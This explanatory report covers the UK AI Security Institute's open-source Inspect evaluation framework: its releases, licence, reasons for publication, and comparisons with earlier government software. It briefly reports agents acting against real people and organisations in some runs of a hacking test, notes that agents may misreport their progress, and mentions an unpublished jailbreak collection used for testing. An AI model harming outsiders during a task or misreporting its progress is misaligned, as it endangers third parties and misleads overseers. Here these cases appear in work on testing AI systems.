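# The Inspect evaluation framework and the UK AI Security Institute's open-source tooling

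## What Inspect is and where it came from

Inspect is a free software framework for testing large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a British government research body, built it and announced its public release on 10 May 2024. The institute uses Inspect for many of its own tests. Since 2024 it has also published related material: a shared collection of ready-made tests, tools for isolating the models under test, a guide to the computing that large-scale testing needs, and a program for making sense of very long test runs.

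### Evaluations and frameworks

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI model can do, or what it will do given the opportunity. In Inspect, every evaluation has a dataset of test items, a solver (the procedure for getting an answer from the model), and a scorer (the rule for grading that answer).

The worked example in an older edition of the AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation tests whether a model can keep track of what other people believe. In one item, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to work out where Hannah will look for it. The dataset pairs this story with the right answer, "pantry". The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and then has it criticise its own work. The reply will probably be a sentence or two long, so a simple text match won't work, and the scorer instead has a model judge whether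 the reply agrees with "pantry".

An evaluation framework, sometimes called a harness, is software that turns a set of test questions and answers into a score for a model. It sends each question to the model, usually over the internet to the company that runs it, and handles dropped connections. It also records each reply so that somebody can check the grading later. Companies use different request formats for their models, but Inspect has built-in support for more than 20 model providers, according to the current edition of the AI Security Institute's documentation, also titled *Inspect*. A tester can therefore run the same test on a rival company's model by changing one setting.

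The AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026), the running list of changes to Inspect, shows that much of this work is dull. Before a fix on 29 May 2024, the whole evaluation stopped if a model made one malformed request to use a tool. After the fix, Inspect reported the error to the model and continued.

An entry dated 9 October 2026 records a fix to how Inspect ordered prompts. In some tests that mix text and images, Inspect had been moving the text after the images, regardless of the order the test's designer had chosen. The developers corrected this and warned that baseline scores on such tests "may shift on rerun", even though the questions and models had not changed. Scores therefore depend partly on the framework, and a comparison between two models is safest when both were tested with the same version of the same software.

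### Why agents are harder to test than chatbots

An agent is a model that works through many steps and uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The current documentation shows a chatbot-style test next to an agent test. The first is SimpleQA, a standard benchmark of short factual questions. The model answers each question once, and a model grades the reply. The second is a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which the agent searches a computer for a hidden piece of text, the flag. The agent runs a command, reads the output and decides what to try next, repeating this until it submits an answer, with up to three attempts.

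Everything before the grading is harder in the agent test, but the grading itself is simpler because the scorer only checks whether the flag appears in the submitted answer.

Testers run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what those commands can reach. The AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that a good sandbox is hard to build because it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, how well it will use them, and whether it will pursue goals of its own. Too many restrictions spoil the test, while too few put outsiders at risk. For example, the institute's *Incident Report* says that in July 2026 it discovered that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single hacking challenge, with internet access switched on.

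Agent tests also break more easily. The institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that these tests depend on many pieces of software, which leaves a lot of room for bugs. An agent that fails because somebody forgot to install a program scores zero, just like an agent that had no idea what to do.

The AI Security Institute usually reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but warns in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that this figure alone can hide important differences. Two agents with similar pass rates may behave differently during the task, and one may be more inclined to do damage or misreport its progress. Finding this out requires reading the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, its requests to use tools and the results. A chatbot's transcript may fill half a page, but Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues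 (2026), in *Transect*, describe agent transcripts that run to hundreds of pages. In the test they used for their demonstration, the agents went through almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

The score also depends on how long the tester lets the agent run. In 2026, researchers at the AI Security Institute raised the usual computing limits on tests in areas from cybersecurity to healthcare, and found that measured ability changed with the limits. A low limit can make a capable agent look weak, which is a serious mistake in a test meant to detect danger.

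### The institute in brief

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a notice on older pages such as its *Fourth progress report*; the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) gives January 2025, which looks like a slip. The institute's *About* page lists a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and places it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's name is out of date: by November 2026 the relevant House of Commons committee was overseeing a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute tests leading models before release, but only with their makers' agreement, because it has no legal power to compel them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance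 Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the missing power as a gap in British law. By October 2026 the government had proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, as Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), but the clause was not yet law.

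### The releases and their dates

Five releases mark the growth of Inspect from a single package into a set of tools.

| Date | Release | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2024 | Inspect | The evaluation framework |
| 13 November 2024 | Inspect Evals | A collection of ready-made evaluations written for Inspect |
| 7 August 2025 | Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit | Three add-ons for running agents in isolation, with guidance on how much isolation a test needs |
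| 18 June 2026 | Engineering Playbook | A guide to the wider computing set-up behind the institute's tests, with links to code where it exists |
| 7 October 2026 | Transect | A package that turns an agent's transcript into an interactive report |

The dates for Inspect Evals, the toolkit and the Playbook come from *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's index of its posts. The date for Transect comes from the institute's announcement, *Transect* (2026).

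Sources disagree on whether Inspect itself was released in April or May 2024. The May date rests on a UK government press release, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), which described the platform as "available from today". The institute's later posts also give May. But *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), published on the European Commission's Interoperable Europe website, puts the launch in April. There is good evidence for the earlier date, as the institute's own index lists a post about open-sourcing Inspect under 21 April 2024, and the changelog has "Initial release" under the same day.

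Ecosyste.ms, an outside catalogue of open-source software, has even earlier traces of Inspect. According to its *inspect-ai* entry, the developers first uploaded a package to PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install software, on 3 April 2024. The catalogue listed it about a minute later. By 26 April it had also processed the list of other software that Inspect depends on, so outsiders could apparently see the code two weeks before the press release. The engineers probably first made the code public in April, before ministers officially launched Inspect on 10 May.

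*Inspect AI* (2024), an archive record dated 10 May 2024, is weaker evidence for the May date than it seems. Its description mentions over 100 ready-made benchmarks, but the institute was still talking about "dozens" that November. Somebody probably wrote the description later and gave the record the date of the announcement.

Work on the framework had begun well before this. The catalogue dates the code repository, the online store where developers keep a project's files and their history, to 14 November 2023, the same month the government founded the institute. JJ Allaire, then on the institute's technical staff, created Inspect. The repository belongs to an account named UKGovernmentBEIS, after the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, a ministry the government had already broken up. The name sometimes puzzles newcomers looking for the institute's code, but the account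 is the right place to find it.

Inspect Evals was announced on 13 November 2024, but Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* mentions several months of earlier work with partners. Sources that date the collection to May 2024 are probably giving the date of the framework or of the earliest benchmarks. The changelog records that developers added two of these, BoolQ and PIQA, to the framework itself on 29 May 2024. The August 2025 toolkit packaged a capability that Inspect already had. Nine months earlier, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had announced its move to Inspect in *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024), and secure sandboxes for agents were among its reasons.

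### The framework and the collection

Inspect is the framework, a Python package called inspect_ai. Inspect Evals is a separate package of over 200 ready-made evaluations that needs the framework to run. The framework works without the collection, so a company can test models using only its own private questions. People often call both "Inspect", an easy mistake because the framework's documentation lists the collection among Inspect's core features.

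The framework and the collection also have different maintainers. The institute develops the framework with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded. It launched the collection with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and outside contributors write many of the tests. The collection's maintainers say in *Inspect Evals*, a page on the charitable funding site Manifund, that they take in evaluations from volunteers, bring them up to standard and refine them based on user feedback. They list the institute as a user.

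The distinction matters when a score looks wrong, because the fault may lie in how a volunteer implemented one benchmark or in the underlying framework, where it could affect hundreds of tests. People also mix up figures for the two. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to the framework alone and more than 200 evaluations in the collection. And if a developer reports that it "used Inspect" on a new model, readers learn which software ran the tests but not which tests were run.

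### What the licence allows

Inspect is open-source software, which means anyone may read, use, change and share its code under the terms of a licence. It uses the MIT licence, one of the shortest and most permissive. Anyone may use the code for any purpose, including in products they sell, as long as they include the copyright notice and licence text with any copy they share. The software comes with no guarantee that it works.

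The MIT licence lets an AI company adapt Inspect and build private tests on the result without publishing any of it. Some other open-source licences require people who distribute a modified version to publish their changes on the same terms. The MIT licence covers Inspect's code, but many evaluations download their questions from elsewhere, and those questions can have their own terms.

The institute could publish future versions of Inspect under stricter terms, but in practice it could not recall the copies people already have. Anyone can use those copies without paying, registering, asking permission or telling the institute.

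## Why the institute published its code

By spring 2024 the institute had a testing framework that worked for its own staff, and it had to decide who else should have it. It could have kept the code internal, shared it only with partner governments and AI companies, or adopted somebody else's framework. If it published, it also had to choose a licence. The institute's 2024 statements explain why it published but don't discuss the alternatives, so part of the case for and against them is inference.

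### The alternatives to publishing

Keeping the framework internal would have been the least work, because the institute wouldn't have had to write public documentation, reply to strangers who found bugs, or worry about breaking other people's tests when it redesigned something. The usual argument for secrecy, that publication helps the wrong people, was fairly weak here because Inspect is mostly infrastructure for running tests, and the sensitive material can be kept in separate packages. Husain (2025) mentions one such package, sheppard, in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, a set of notes on a lecture by Allaire. It is an internal collection of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safety training) that the institute's testers can plug into the public framework without publishing them.

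If the institute had kept its code secret, AI companies would have had to accept scores from software they couldn't examine, and other testers would have gone on building the same parts themselves. A British public body also can't promise that its code will stay private. In *Never Open* (2024), the Data Science Campus, a unit of the Office for National Statistics, warned that unpublished code could fall within a freedom of information request. There are exemptions, but the body must respond within 20 working days, which leaves little time to check years of old code for anything sensitive.

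The institute could realistically have taken a middle course and shared Inspect only with partners. Britain had just agreed to work with the United States on testing and was about to announce a partnership with Canada. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 11 countries and the leading AI companies had also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. Sharing Inspect with this group would have reached many of the people who test the most advanced models. The institute would have known who had the code and might have got something in return.

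If the institute hadn't published its code, every new user would have needed an agreement, and most universities, start-ups and charities would have gone without. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, wanted a wider group of users. In the institute's May 2024 progress report, he wrote that AI needed coordination "across borders and institutions" and that open source could provide some of it. He included academia, start-ups and civil society among those with a role.

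EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published its open-source LM Evaluation Harness years before Inspect was released. Some early coverage of Inspect gives the impression that there was no existing framework to adopt. *AI Safety Institute Launches AI Model Safety Testing Tool Platform* (Wodecki, 2024) reported an absence of safety testing tools for developers, and Interoperable Europe wrongly called Inspect the first open-source tool for evaluating AI. *Evals*, a list of talks from July 2024, has a session on the harness next to Allaire's session on Inspect.

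Joining an established project would have given the institute ready-made benchmarks and an existing community. It may have built its own framework because it needed more flexibility. The description of Allaire's talk presents Inspect as easy to use for simple benchmarks but flexible enough for "highly complex evals". The institute was already preparing to test agents, and building on EleutherAI's harness would have required the maintainers to accept some large changes. By spring 2024 the institute had also spent months on its own code, and switching would have wasted that work.

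### The choice of licence

Software written by civil servants falls under Crown copyright, and its default licence is the Open Government Licence, which departments also use for documents and data. The National Archives' *Open software licences* allows a team to choose another open-source licence if the technical benefits save taxpayers money. Wider adoption is one accepted reason, because outside programmers may improve the software or British industry may profit from it. The institute's choice of the MIT licence departed from the default but was ordinary. The Government Digital Service, which sets technical standards for departments, also uses that licence, according to the UK government's *Making source code open and reusable*.

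A stricter licence could have put off the users the institute most wanted and got little from them in exchange. Its appeal is that the taxpayers who funded Inspect would also get companies' improvements to it, but such licences normally bind only those who distribute their modified version, and an AI company running private tests distributes nothing. Its lawyers might still hesitate to combine the code with the company's own.

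The MIT licence lets companies keep their changes to Inspect private, but they have a practical reason to contribute them. The institute's developers maintain any change they accept into the public code, whereas a company has to adapt its private changes to each new version itself.

The institute would have found it very hard to enforce a limit restricting Inspect to safety work, though it might also have wanted one to stop people using the framework to make models better at hacking. The limit would also have gone against government guidance, which tells teams to choose a licence compatible with the Open Source Initiative. That body maintains the usual definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on what people use the software for.

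### The stated reasons

In its press release of 10 May 2024, the UK government said that publishing Inspect would allow a "consistent approach" to safety evaluations around the world. It also said this was the first such release by a state-backed body. In the same press release, Hogarth said that successful collaboration depended on "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations". He hoped that other safety institutes, research organisations and universities would build on Inspect as well as use it.

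Hogarth also presented the release as a contribution in return for earlier open work. He named GPT-NeoX, Pythia and OLMo, three language-model projects whose makers had published their training data and code along with the models, and called Inspect "our effort to contribute back". The comparison slightly overstates the institute's openness, since those projects published nearly everything and the institute kept many of its tests private. GPT-NeoX and Pythia came from EleutherAI, whose harness the institute hadn't built on.

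Allaire (2024), the engineer who led the work, gave the fullest explanation about six months later in *Case study*, writing that the institute chose open source because it needed to build trust and encourage wide participation. Outside researchers could check its methods. A free licence made it easier for anybody to use or improve the platform, and contributors from many organisations could make it more reliable than one team could alone. Allaire added that this approach made the institute a "thought leader", with influence over the standards and practices that others in the market follow.

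Publishing the code gives people good reason to trust the framework, because anybody can read how it turns a model's answers into a score, but it gives them less reason to trust the institute's findings. Allaire wrote that outsiders could validate the platform's results as well as its methods, but they can rerun a test only if the test is public too. He may have written about influence partly because the piece was for OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open source, and the theme of its report was "Open Source and Market Shaping".

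In June 2026 Allaire, by then at Meridian Labs, said he had created Inspect to give governments, researchers and AI companies "a strong technical foundation" for testing and understanding advanced models together. He was speaking in the AI Security Institute's announcement of its Engineering Playbook. The institute said there that every team attempting serious testing builds much of the same infrastructure from scratch and rarely documents it. The institute wanted to spare others that work, and suggested that organisations could use the Playbook for "building their own AISI".

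### Technical and political reasons

Some of these reasons would apply to anyone who tests models, regardless of what their government wanted. When Allaire announced Inspect Evals, he complained that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks in isolation. They duplicated work, skipped peer review and ran fewer tests than they wanted. If five organisations each write their own version of a hacking test and get different scores for the same model, the cause could be a bug or a difference in the instructions, and nobody can tell without seeing all five sets of code. With shared code, they can at least look for the cause in the same place. Allaire's 2025 lecture, as Husain recorded it, also gave reproducibility as the main motive, with common tools and a single command to run almost any benchmark.

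The political reasons are clearest in the comments of Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary. She said that she had "cleared" the platform for release and that this "cements our position as the world leader in this space". The launch came less than two weeks before an international AI summit in Seoul. On the same day, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set out the government's wider position that Britain was not legislating on AI and was "pro-open source". *How the UK can stay one move ahead in AI policy chess* (Brock, 2024) quoted this position with approval. A free testing tool suited the government's policy because it could offer companies a way to check their own models without passing a law to make them do it.

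Testers need a consistent approach to compare results, and the country that supplies the common methods may also gain influence over what everyone measures.

Politics probably explains the timing and the ministerial publicity better than it explains the decision to publish. The code seems to have been public before Donelan announced it. The institute also kept publishing tools after Sunak's government lost office in July 2024, when it no longer needed to showcase his policy. Allaire, meanwhile, kept citing the technical reasons from 2024 to 2026.

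### Whether government rules required publication

British government policy already favoured publishing code. *Make new source code open* sets out the twelfth point of the Service Standard, the UK government's list of requirements for digital public services. Under this point, teams must publish all new source code or convincingly explain why they keep any part closed. The reasoning is that the public has paid for the code. Publishing it also lets other departments reuse it and makes government less dependent on a single supplier.

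The Standard probably did not force the institute to publish its code, because it applies more narrowly than its wording suggests. According to the UK government's *Check if you need to meet the Service Standard*, central government teams must have a service assessed if it is "transactional", meaning that people use it to exchange things such as money, information or permission, or to submit personal details that change a government record. Renewing a passport online is an example. Inspect is a package that people download and run on their own computers, so it almost certainly needed no assessment. The Central Digital and Data Office, which was then in charge of the Standard, admitted in *How government defines a service* (2024) that its guidance and checks focused mainly on transactional services.

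The UK government's *Technology Code of Practice* applies to all government technology projects, including Inspect, and one of its 13 points is to publish code and use open-source software. But the policy is worded as advice. Teams "should" use it and follow as many points as are practical.

The government enforces the code of practice mainly through budgets. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), technology minister Ian Murray said that until the end of March 2026, officials checked large spending proposals against the code and the Service Standard before approving them. The thresholds were £100,000 for public-facing digital services and £1 million for other technology, over a project's whole life. Even above those thresholds, Murray said, the requirement was only to give open source "full consideration".

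Departments often don't publish their code. In September 2023, only 103 of the Data Science Campus's 596 code repositories were public, although its staff generally agreed that openness was preferable and was allowed for many projects.

The institute's conduct doesn't look like routine compliance either. Under government guidance, teams should write code in the open from the start, because checking a finished project for secrets and security flaws is slow and expensive. The institute apparently worked in private for about five months and then sought a minister's clearance. Hogarth wrote that he wasn't sure how common it was for governments to ship open-source software, which suggests he didn't think he was following a standing rule. The policy probably wasn't the reason the institute published its code, though it made publication easy to defend.

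The government's policy on open code would have mattered more if the institute had wanted to keep the framework closed. The accepted grounds for secrecy are narrow and include unannounced government policy, fraud detection and certain security risks. A general-purpose testing framework fits none of them well, though tests for dangerous abilities fit the security exception much better.

The government has since kept this policy despite concerns about AI. According to The Stack's *UK gov tells public sector to keep publishing code*, the Government Digital Service told departments in May 2026 to keep publishing by default, after the National Health Service had reportedly withdrawn public code. Technology leaders had asked whether AI was now so good at finding security flaws that open code had become too dangerous. The UK government's *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*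 cites the institute's tests as evidence that the threat is growing, but concludes that access to source code usually gives attackers only a small extra advantage and that slow repairs are the bigger danger.

A team that wants an exception must now write a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what publication would give them and how harm could realistically follow. The exception should be narrow and temporary. A team that publishes also has obligations, including naming an owner, providing a contact for security reports and agreeing deadlines for fixing serious flaws.

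### First reactions

Early public reactions were mostly favourable, though several came from people with a professional interest in open source. Jackson (2024) collected some of them in *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. Deborah Raji, an AI accountability researcher at Mozilla, praised the release as evidence of what public investment in open-source tools can do. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, wanted a public leaderboard comparing models' results. Linux Foundation Europe said the release matched its call for more open source from the public sector.

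An Inspect score measures how well a model did on whichever test the user chose, so a high score on a hacking test may mean the model is less safe. Some of the enthusiasm for Inspect rested on a misunderstanding of these scores. Veera Siivonen of Saidot, an AI governance company, told Wodecki that Inspect could "provide a safety score", and Jackson wrote that its score showed how safe a model was.

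Amanda Brock, OpenUK's chief executive, made the most detailed case for the release. She called the use of open source "a stroke of genius", and argued in a BetaNews article, *A practical solution to the AI challenge*, that anyone who wanted to build a testing platform would be more likely to start from the British code than from nothing. AI companies could read the code and write whatever they needed to connect it to their own systems. They could also test themselves, which mattered because the institute had said it couldn't test everything. If enough of them did so, Inspect would become the standard in practice without anyone imposing it.

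The point about connecting systems is the best-supported part of this argument because it follows directly from having the code. The rest was a forecast, which Brock tied to her view that the European Union had made a mistake by legislating. Interoperable Europe saw a different use for the software, suggesting that open-source evaluation tools might help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

Brock was more guarded when she spoke to Wodecki. She said the only measure of success was how many companies had committed to using the platform. She added that, with Britain slow to regulate, the platform "simply has to be successful" if the country was to have a place in the future of AI.

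## What earlier government software releases show

Brock measured success by how many companies would commit to Inspect. Other government agencies had already published software and waited to see who would use it, in some cases more than 20 years earlier. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, are useful comparisons because many potential users had good reasons to be wary of them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have both published tools for testing AI, so their releases are closer in subject to the institute's.

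| Public since | Release | Agency | Licence | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | SELinux | NSA | GPL | Limits what each program on a Linux computer may do |
| September 2011 | Accumulo | NSA | Apache 2.0 | Stores very large datasets, with access labels on individual items |
| December 2015 | Gaffer | GCHQ | Apache 2.0 | Stores and searches networks of linked data |
| November 2016 | CyberChef | GCHQ | Apache 2.0 | Decodes and converts data in a web browser |
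| March 2019 | Ghidra | NSA | Apache 2.0 | Helps analysts work out what a finished program does |
| 2022 | Dioptra | NIST | CC BY 4.0 | Measures how attacks affect machine-learning models |
| June 2023 | AI Verify | IMDA | Apache 2.0 | Tests AI models against governance principles |
| May 2024 | Project Moonshot | IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation | Apache 2.0 | Tests large language models |

The Apache licence is about as permissive as Inspect's MIT licence, but it also grants users rights to any patents that cover the code. The GPL is stricter and puts conditions on distributing modified versions. The agencies seem to have withheld little of the tools themselves, but the security agencies did withhold the data they processed and the details of how they used the software.

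### How a distrusted agency won users

On an ordinary Linux computer in 2000, a program could usually do anything the person running it could. An attacker who took over a web server could therefore read every file that the server's account could read. With SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux), an administrator can set limits that neither a program nor its user can override, and so confine the web server to the files it needs. The NSA published SELinux to show that such controls could work in a mainstream operating system. It hoped the software industry would adopt them, which would also make the products that government buys more secure. The choice of licence was easy because the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, already used the GPL.

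In 2001 Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, declined to commit Linux to a single security system such as the NSA's SELinux, and asked for a general interface that competing systems could use. The NSA's engineers helped build this interface and reworked SELinux to fit it. SELinux entered the standard kernel in 2003. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, added it to its main product in 2005, and Google enforced it throughout Android from 2014.

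The NSA lost some control over SELinux's design but reached far more people than it could have alone. People who distrusted the agency could read the code, switch SELinux off or choose a rival such as AppArmor. By 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks gave the public much stronger reasons to distrust the NSA, outside programmers had been reviewing and changing SELinux for over a decade.

Ghidra had less time to earn trust. It is a tool for reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Security analysts do this to understand malicious software. CyberScoop reported that the NSA first used Ghidra in secret, then let military analysts and contractors use it in unclassified settings, and finally released it to everyone. WikiLeaks had already revealed its existence in 2017 by publishing CIA documents, according to Vice.

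Rob Joyce, the NSA adviser who presented Ghidra at a security conference in March 2019, told CyberScoop that the agency wanted people to understand its defensive work. He also expected outsiders to build additions to the tool and help improve it. Recruitment was probably another motive, since *Four Years Later* (2023), an NSA article celebrating the release, ends with links to the agency's careers pages.

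Many people suspected a backdoor, a hidden way for the NSA to get into their computers. Help Net Security's *NSA unveils Ghidra reverse engineering tool at RSA Conference 2019* (2019) guessed that many users had installed Ghidra on a spare computer for the time being. Joyce answered that security professionals were "the last community" to whom anyone would want to release software with a backdoor. This is a good argument, though it depends on users being able to examine the software. Within a day of the release, Matthew Hickey, a security researcher, found that Ghidra's debug mode could let an attacker run commands on a user's machine. The mode was off by default, and he published a one-line fix.

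Hickey's discovery looked embarrassing, but it also gave people a reason to believe that outsiders would find a backdoor if there was one. It couldn't prove that Ghidra had no backdoor. The NSA made checking easier on 4 April, when it released the full source code, a month after the program itself, according to its news index. In August, two NSA researchers explained at Black Hat, another security conference, how the agency had built and released Ghidra (Sheridan, 2019, *NSA Researchers Talk Development, Release of Ghidra SRE Tool*).

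The price also helped, since a licence for IDA Pro, the leading commercial tool, could cost thousands of dollars. The NSA reported that the public had downloaded Ghidra more than a million times by March 2023, by which time the agency had issued 26 further releases. Downloads overstate the number of users because one person may download every version. But the agency also described wide use in university courses and at major technology companies, and New Hampshire used Ghidra in its forensic analysis of a 2020 election for state representative. The NSA accepted some improvements from the public but kept control of the project.

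To use either tool, people had to trust only software they could examine and run on their own machines, not the NSA in general. Inspect has the same advantage with AI companies, which can use it without sending the institute anything.

### Accumulo and the Senate's objection

Accumulo is a database for very large collections of information. The NSA began building it in 2008, following a design called BigTable that Google had published two years earlier. The NSA's main addition was a label on each item of data that states who may see it. For example, an item labelled "(A&B)|C" is visible to any user who has both permissions A and B, or who has permission C. An intelligence agency can use such labels to keep information at different levels of secrecy in the same database.

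In 2011 the NSA offered Accumulo to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. According to the *Accumulo Proposal*, hundreds of developers were already using it, mostly in government. Its creators hoped it would also be useful in health care and other fields with privacy concerns. They offered about 200,000 lines of code but left some projects built on Accumulo for possible release later. Seven people would initially have the right to change the project's code, four from the NSA and three from private companies.

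Apache already had HBase, another open-source database based on BigTable. Accumulo's developers admitted they might be able to add its features to HBase, but said the work would slow both projects considerably. They expected to exchange ideas with HBase's developers and perhaps merge the projects one day. The institute may have reasoned similarly when it built Inspect instead of extending EleutherAI's harness.

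The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) praised the NSA for using open-source software in most of its cloud computing but said that it should have worked with industry to add its security features to an existing database. The committee argued that a separate government database would have far fewer developers and wouldn't work with the tools others were writing for HBase and its rivals. It expected the industry to "pass NSA by in a hurry", leaving the government with a slower and more expensive product. It was especially concerned because the NSA was urging the whole Department of Defense to adopt its system.

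The committee proposed to ban the rest of the department from using Accumulo after September 2013 unless the department's chief information officer certified either that no viable commercial open-source database had comparable security or that Accumulo had become a successful open-source project. The committee's report described the NSA as still "proposing" Accumulo to Apache, but the Apache Software Foundation's *Accumulo Incubation Status* shows that Apache had made it a full project in March 2012, more than two months before the report.

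A strategist at Red Hat criticized the ban in *The Accumulo challenge, part I*. He agreed that government shouldn't maintain a duplicate of something the private sector already provides, but he thought the NSA was right to publish its work and that Congress shouldn't blacklist a particular program. His main worry was the requirement for "adequate industry support and diversification". If officials applied it to other open-source projects, they could reject good software because only one company supported it, while proprietary software faced no such test. Red Hat had a commercial interest in this argument because it sold open-source software to the government, but he was right that the requirement created a double standard.

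Congress dropped the ban in December 2012. According to the negotiators' statement, published by the House Rules Committee Democrats, the Defense Department had already judged Accumulo a successful project with commercial support. Under the final version, the department had to study the available databases, buy such tools competitively, and explain any exceptions to Congress. The negotiators supported open source but warned that officials could use it as a "banner" for in-house programs that competed unfairly with private companies.

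The committee was partly right about the market. In 2018 DB-Engines, a website that ranks databases by popularity, placed Accumulo third in its class, behind Cassandra and HBase, the two projects the committee had preferred. HBase had also added its own access labels in 2014. But Accumulo survived, and in April 2026 its maintainers reported moderate to high activity and 43 people who could change the code, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Accumulo* (2026). The NSA gained outside developers and commercial suppliers. It also lost some of its own developers, who left to found Sqrrl, a company based on Accumulo that Amazon later bought.

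The committee mainly complained that the NSA had built a separate database and was pressing others to use it. The committee did not object to publication, and treated the move to Apache as an attempt to repair the damage. Critics of Inspect could similarly complain that the institute did not join an existing project. Publishing the code weakens this complaint because rival projects can copy its useful ideas, as HBase did with access labels.

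### GCHQ's mixed results

GCHQ published Gaffer in December 2015, while Parliament was examining a controversial surveillance bill. The agency may have wanted to make a gesture of openness at that time, and the release also let potential recruits see what kind of engineering it did. Gaffer stores information as a network, such as people connected by phone calls, and summarises it so that an analyst can search very large collections. GCHQ built it on Accumulo, so the NSA's release was useful to at least one close ally. Few organisations have data on that scale and the staff to run such a system, and Gaffer has remained a specialist tool.

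CyberChef did much better. A GCHQ analyst developed it over several years in time set aside for new ideas, and the agency released it in November 2016. It is a web page where users combine simple operations, such as decoding a message and then decompressing the result. It runs entirely in the browser, so users can paste in sensitive material without sending it to GCHQ. Security analysts around the world use it, and it is popular in teaching and hacking competitions. GCHQ warns people not to rely on its encryption functions for security.

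GCHQ released both tools within a year of each other under the same licence, so neither its reputation nor the licence can explain why CyberChef became so much more popular. The number of people who needed each tool and how quickly they could start using it probably explain most of the difference.

### Was Inspect the first?

The British government said in May 2024 that Inspect was the first AI safety testing platform from a state-backed body to be released for wider use. Singapore had a strong earlier claim, because IMDA began an international pilot of AI Verify in May 2022 and published the code in June 2023. IMDA wanted companies to be able to show that their AI was responsible without waiting for regulation, and Sunak's government later took much the same position.

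A company runs AI Verify on its own computers. The software tests how fairly a model treats different groups, how far its decisions can be explained, and how well it performs on altered inputs. The company also answers questions about its procedures. The resulting report covers 11 principles, including safety, but IMDA sets no standard for passing.

IMDA also set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop the toolkit. Google, IBM, Microsoft and Red Hat were among its leading members, and it had more than 60 others at launch. A company's membership is weak evidence that it uses the toolkit, because it can join without testing anything. Singapore did gain some influence over the wider discussion. In October 2023 IMDA and NIST published a document showing how AI Verify corresponded to NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

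NIST's Dioptra was public even earlier, in 2022, though NIST released a fuller version in July 2024. It lets researchers attack a machine-learning model under controlled conditions and measure the damage, for example by corrupting some of the training data and checking how much less accurate the model becomes. NIST designed Dioptra for security research, and it seems to have attracted far fewer users than the security agencies' popular tools. Its unusual licence partly reflects American law, under which work by federal employees has no copyright in the United States.

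The British claim was therefore wrong as worded. Its defenders could say that "AI safety testing" meant testing large language models for dangerous abilities. When IMDA published AI Verify, the software could not test such models. It tested more traditional systems that make predictions from tables or images. Dioptra also focused on attacks against conventional machine-learning models.

Inspect was probably first in this narrower sense. Singapore released Project Moonshot on 31 May 2024, three weeks after the Inspect press release. Moonshot connects to a language model, runs collections of benchmark questions and helps testers look for prompts that produce harmful answers. The two governments had built overlapping tools at the same time, although both wanted more consistent testing across borders.

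### Did AI-found flaws change the advice?

A government can change its mind about publishing code. On 29 April 2026, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told staff to make all its open-source repositories private by default, as HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reports that the rule applied from 11 May, with public access only in exceptional cases.

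Researchers had told NHS England that Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, could find serious flaws in open-source software used across the health service. A former government official published a leaked explanation in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026). In the explanation, a senior technical person reportedly said the code would stay closed "until we're on top of that risk", which suggests NHS England meant the closure to be temporary.

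Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, one of the researchers who found the flaws, told HSJ that closing the code would not improve security. Much of it was already out of NHS England's control. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) gives estimates ranging from nearly 200 to over 850 closed repositories, and independent researchers had already saved copies of the affected code.

Unlike NHS England, the UK government kept publication as the default in its guidance of 14 May. It didn't name the NHS, but it warned that a private repository can give a team a false sense of security and reduce the pressure to fix faults. Reopening the code also becomes harder over time because the team has to check everything it wrote while the repository was closed.

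Under the guidance, a team also couldn't use secrecy to make up for poor maintenance. A team that can't repair its software quickly has to find the staff to do so or retire the system. It may seek an exception only after meeting the requirements on ownership, security reports and repairs. If nobody maintains a repository, the team must label it clearly and archive it.

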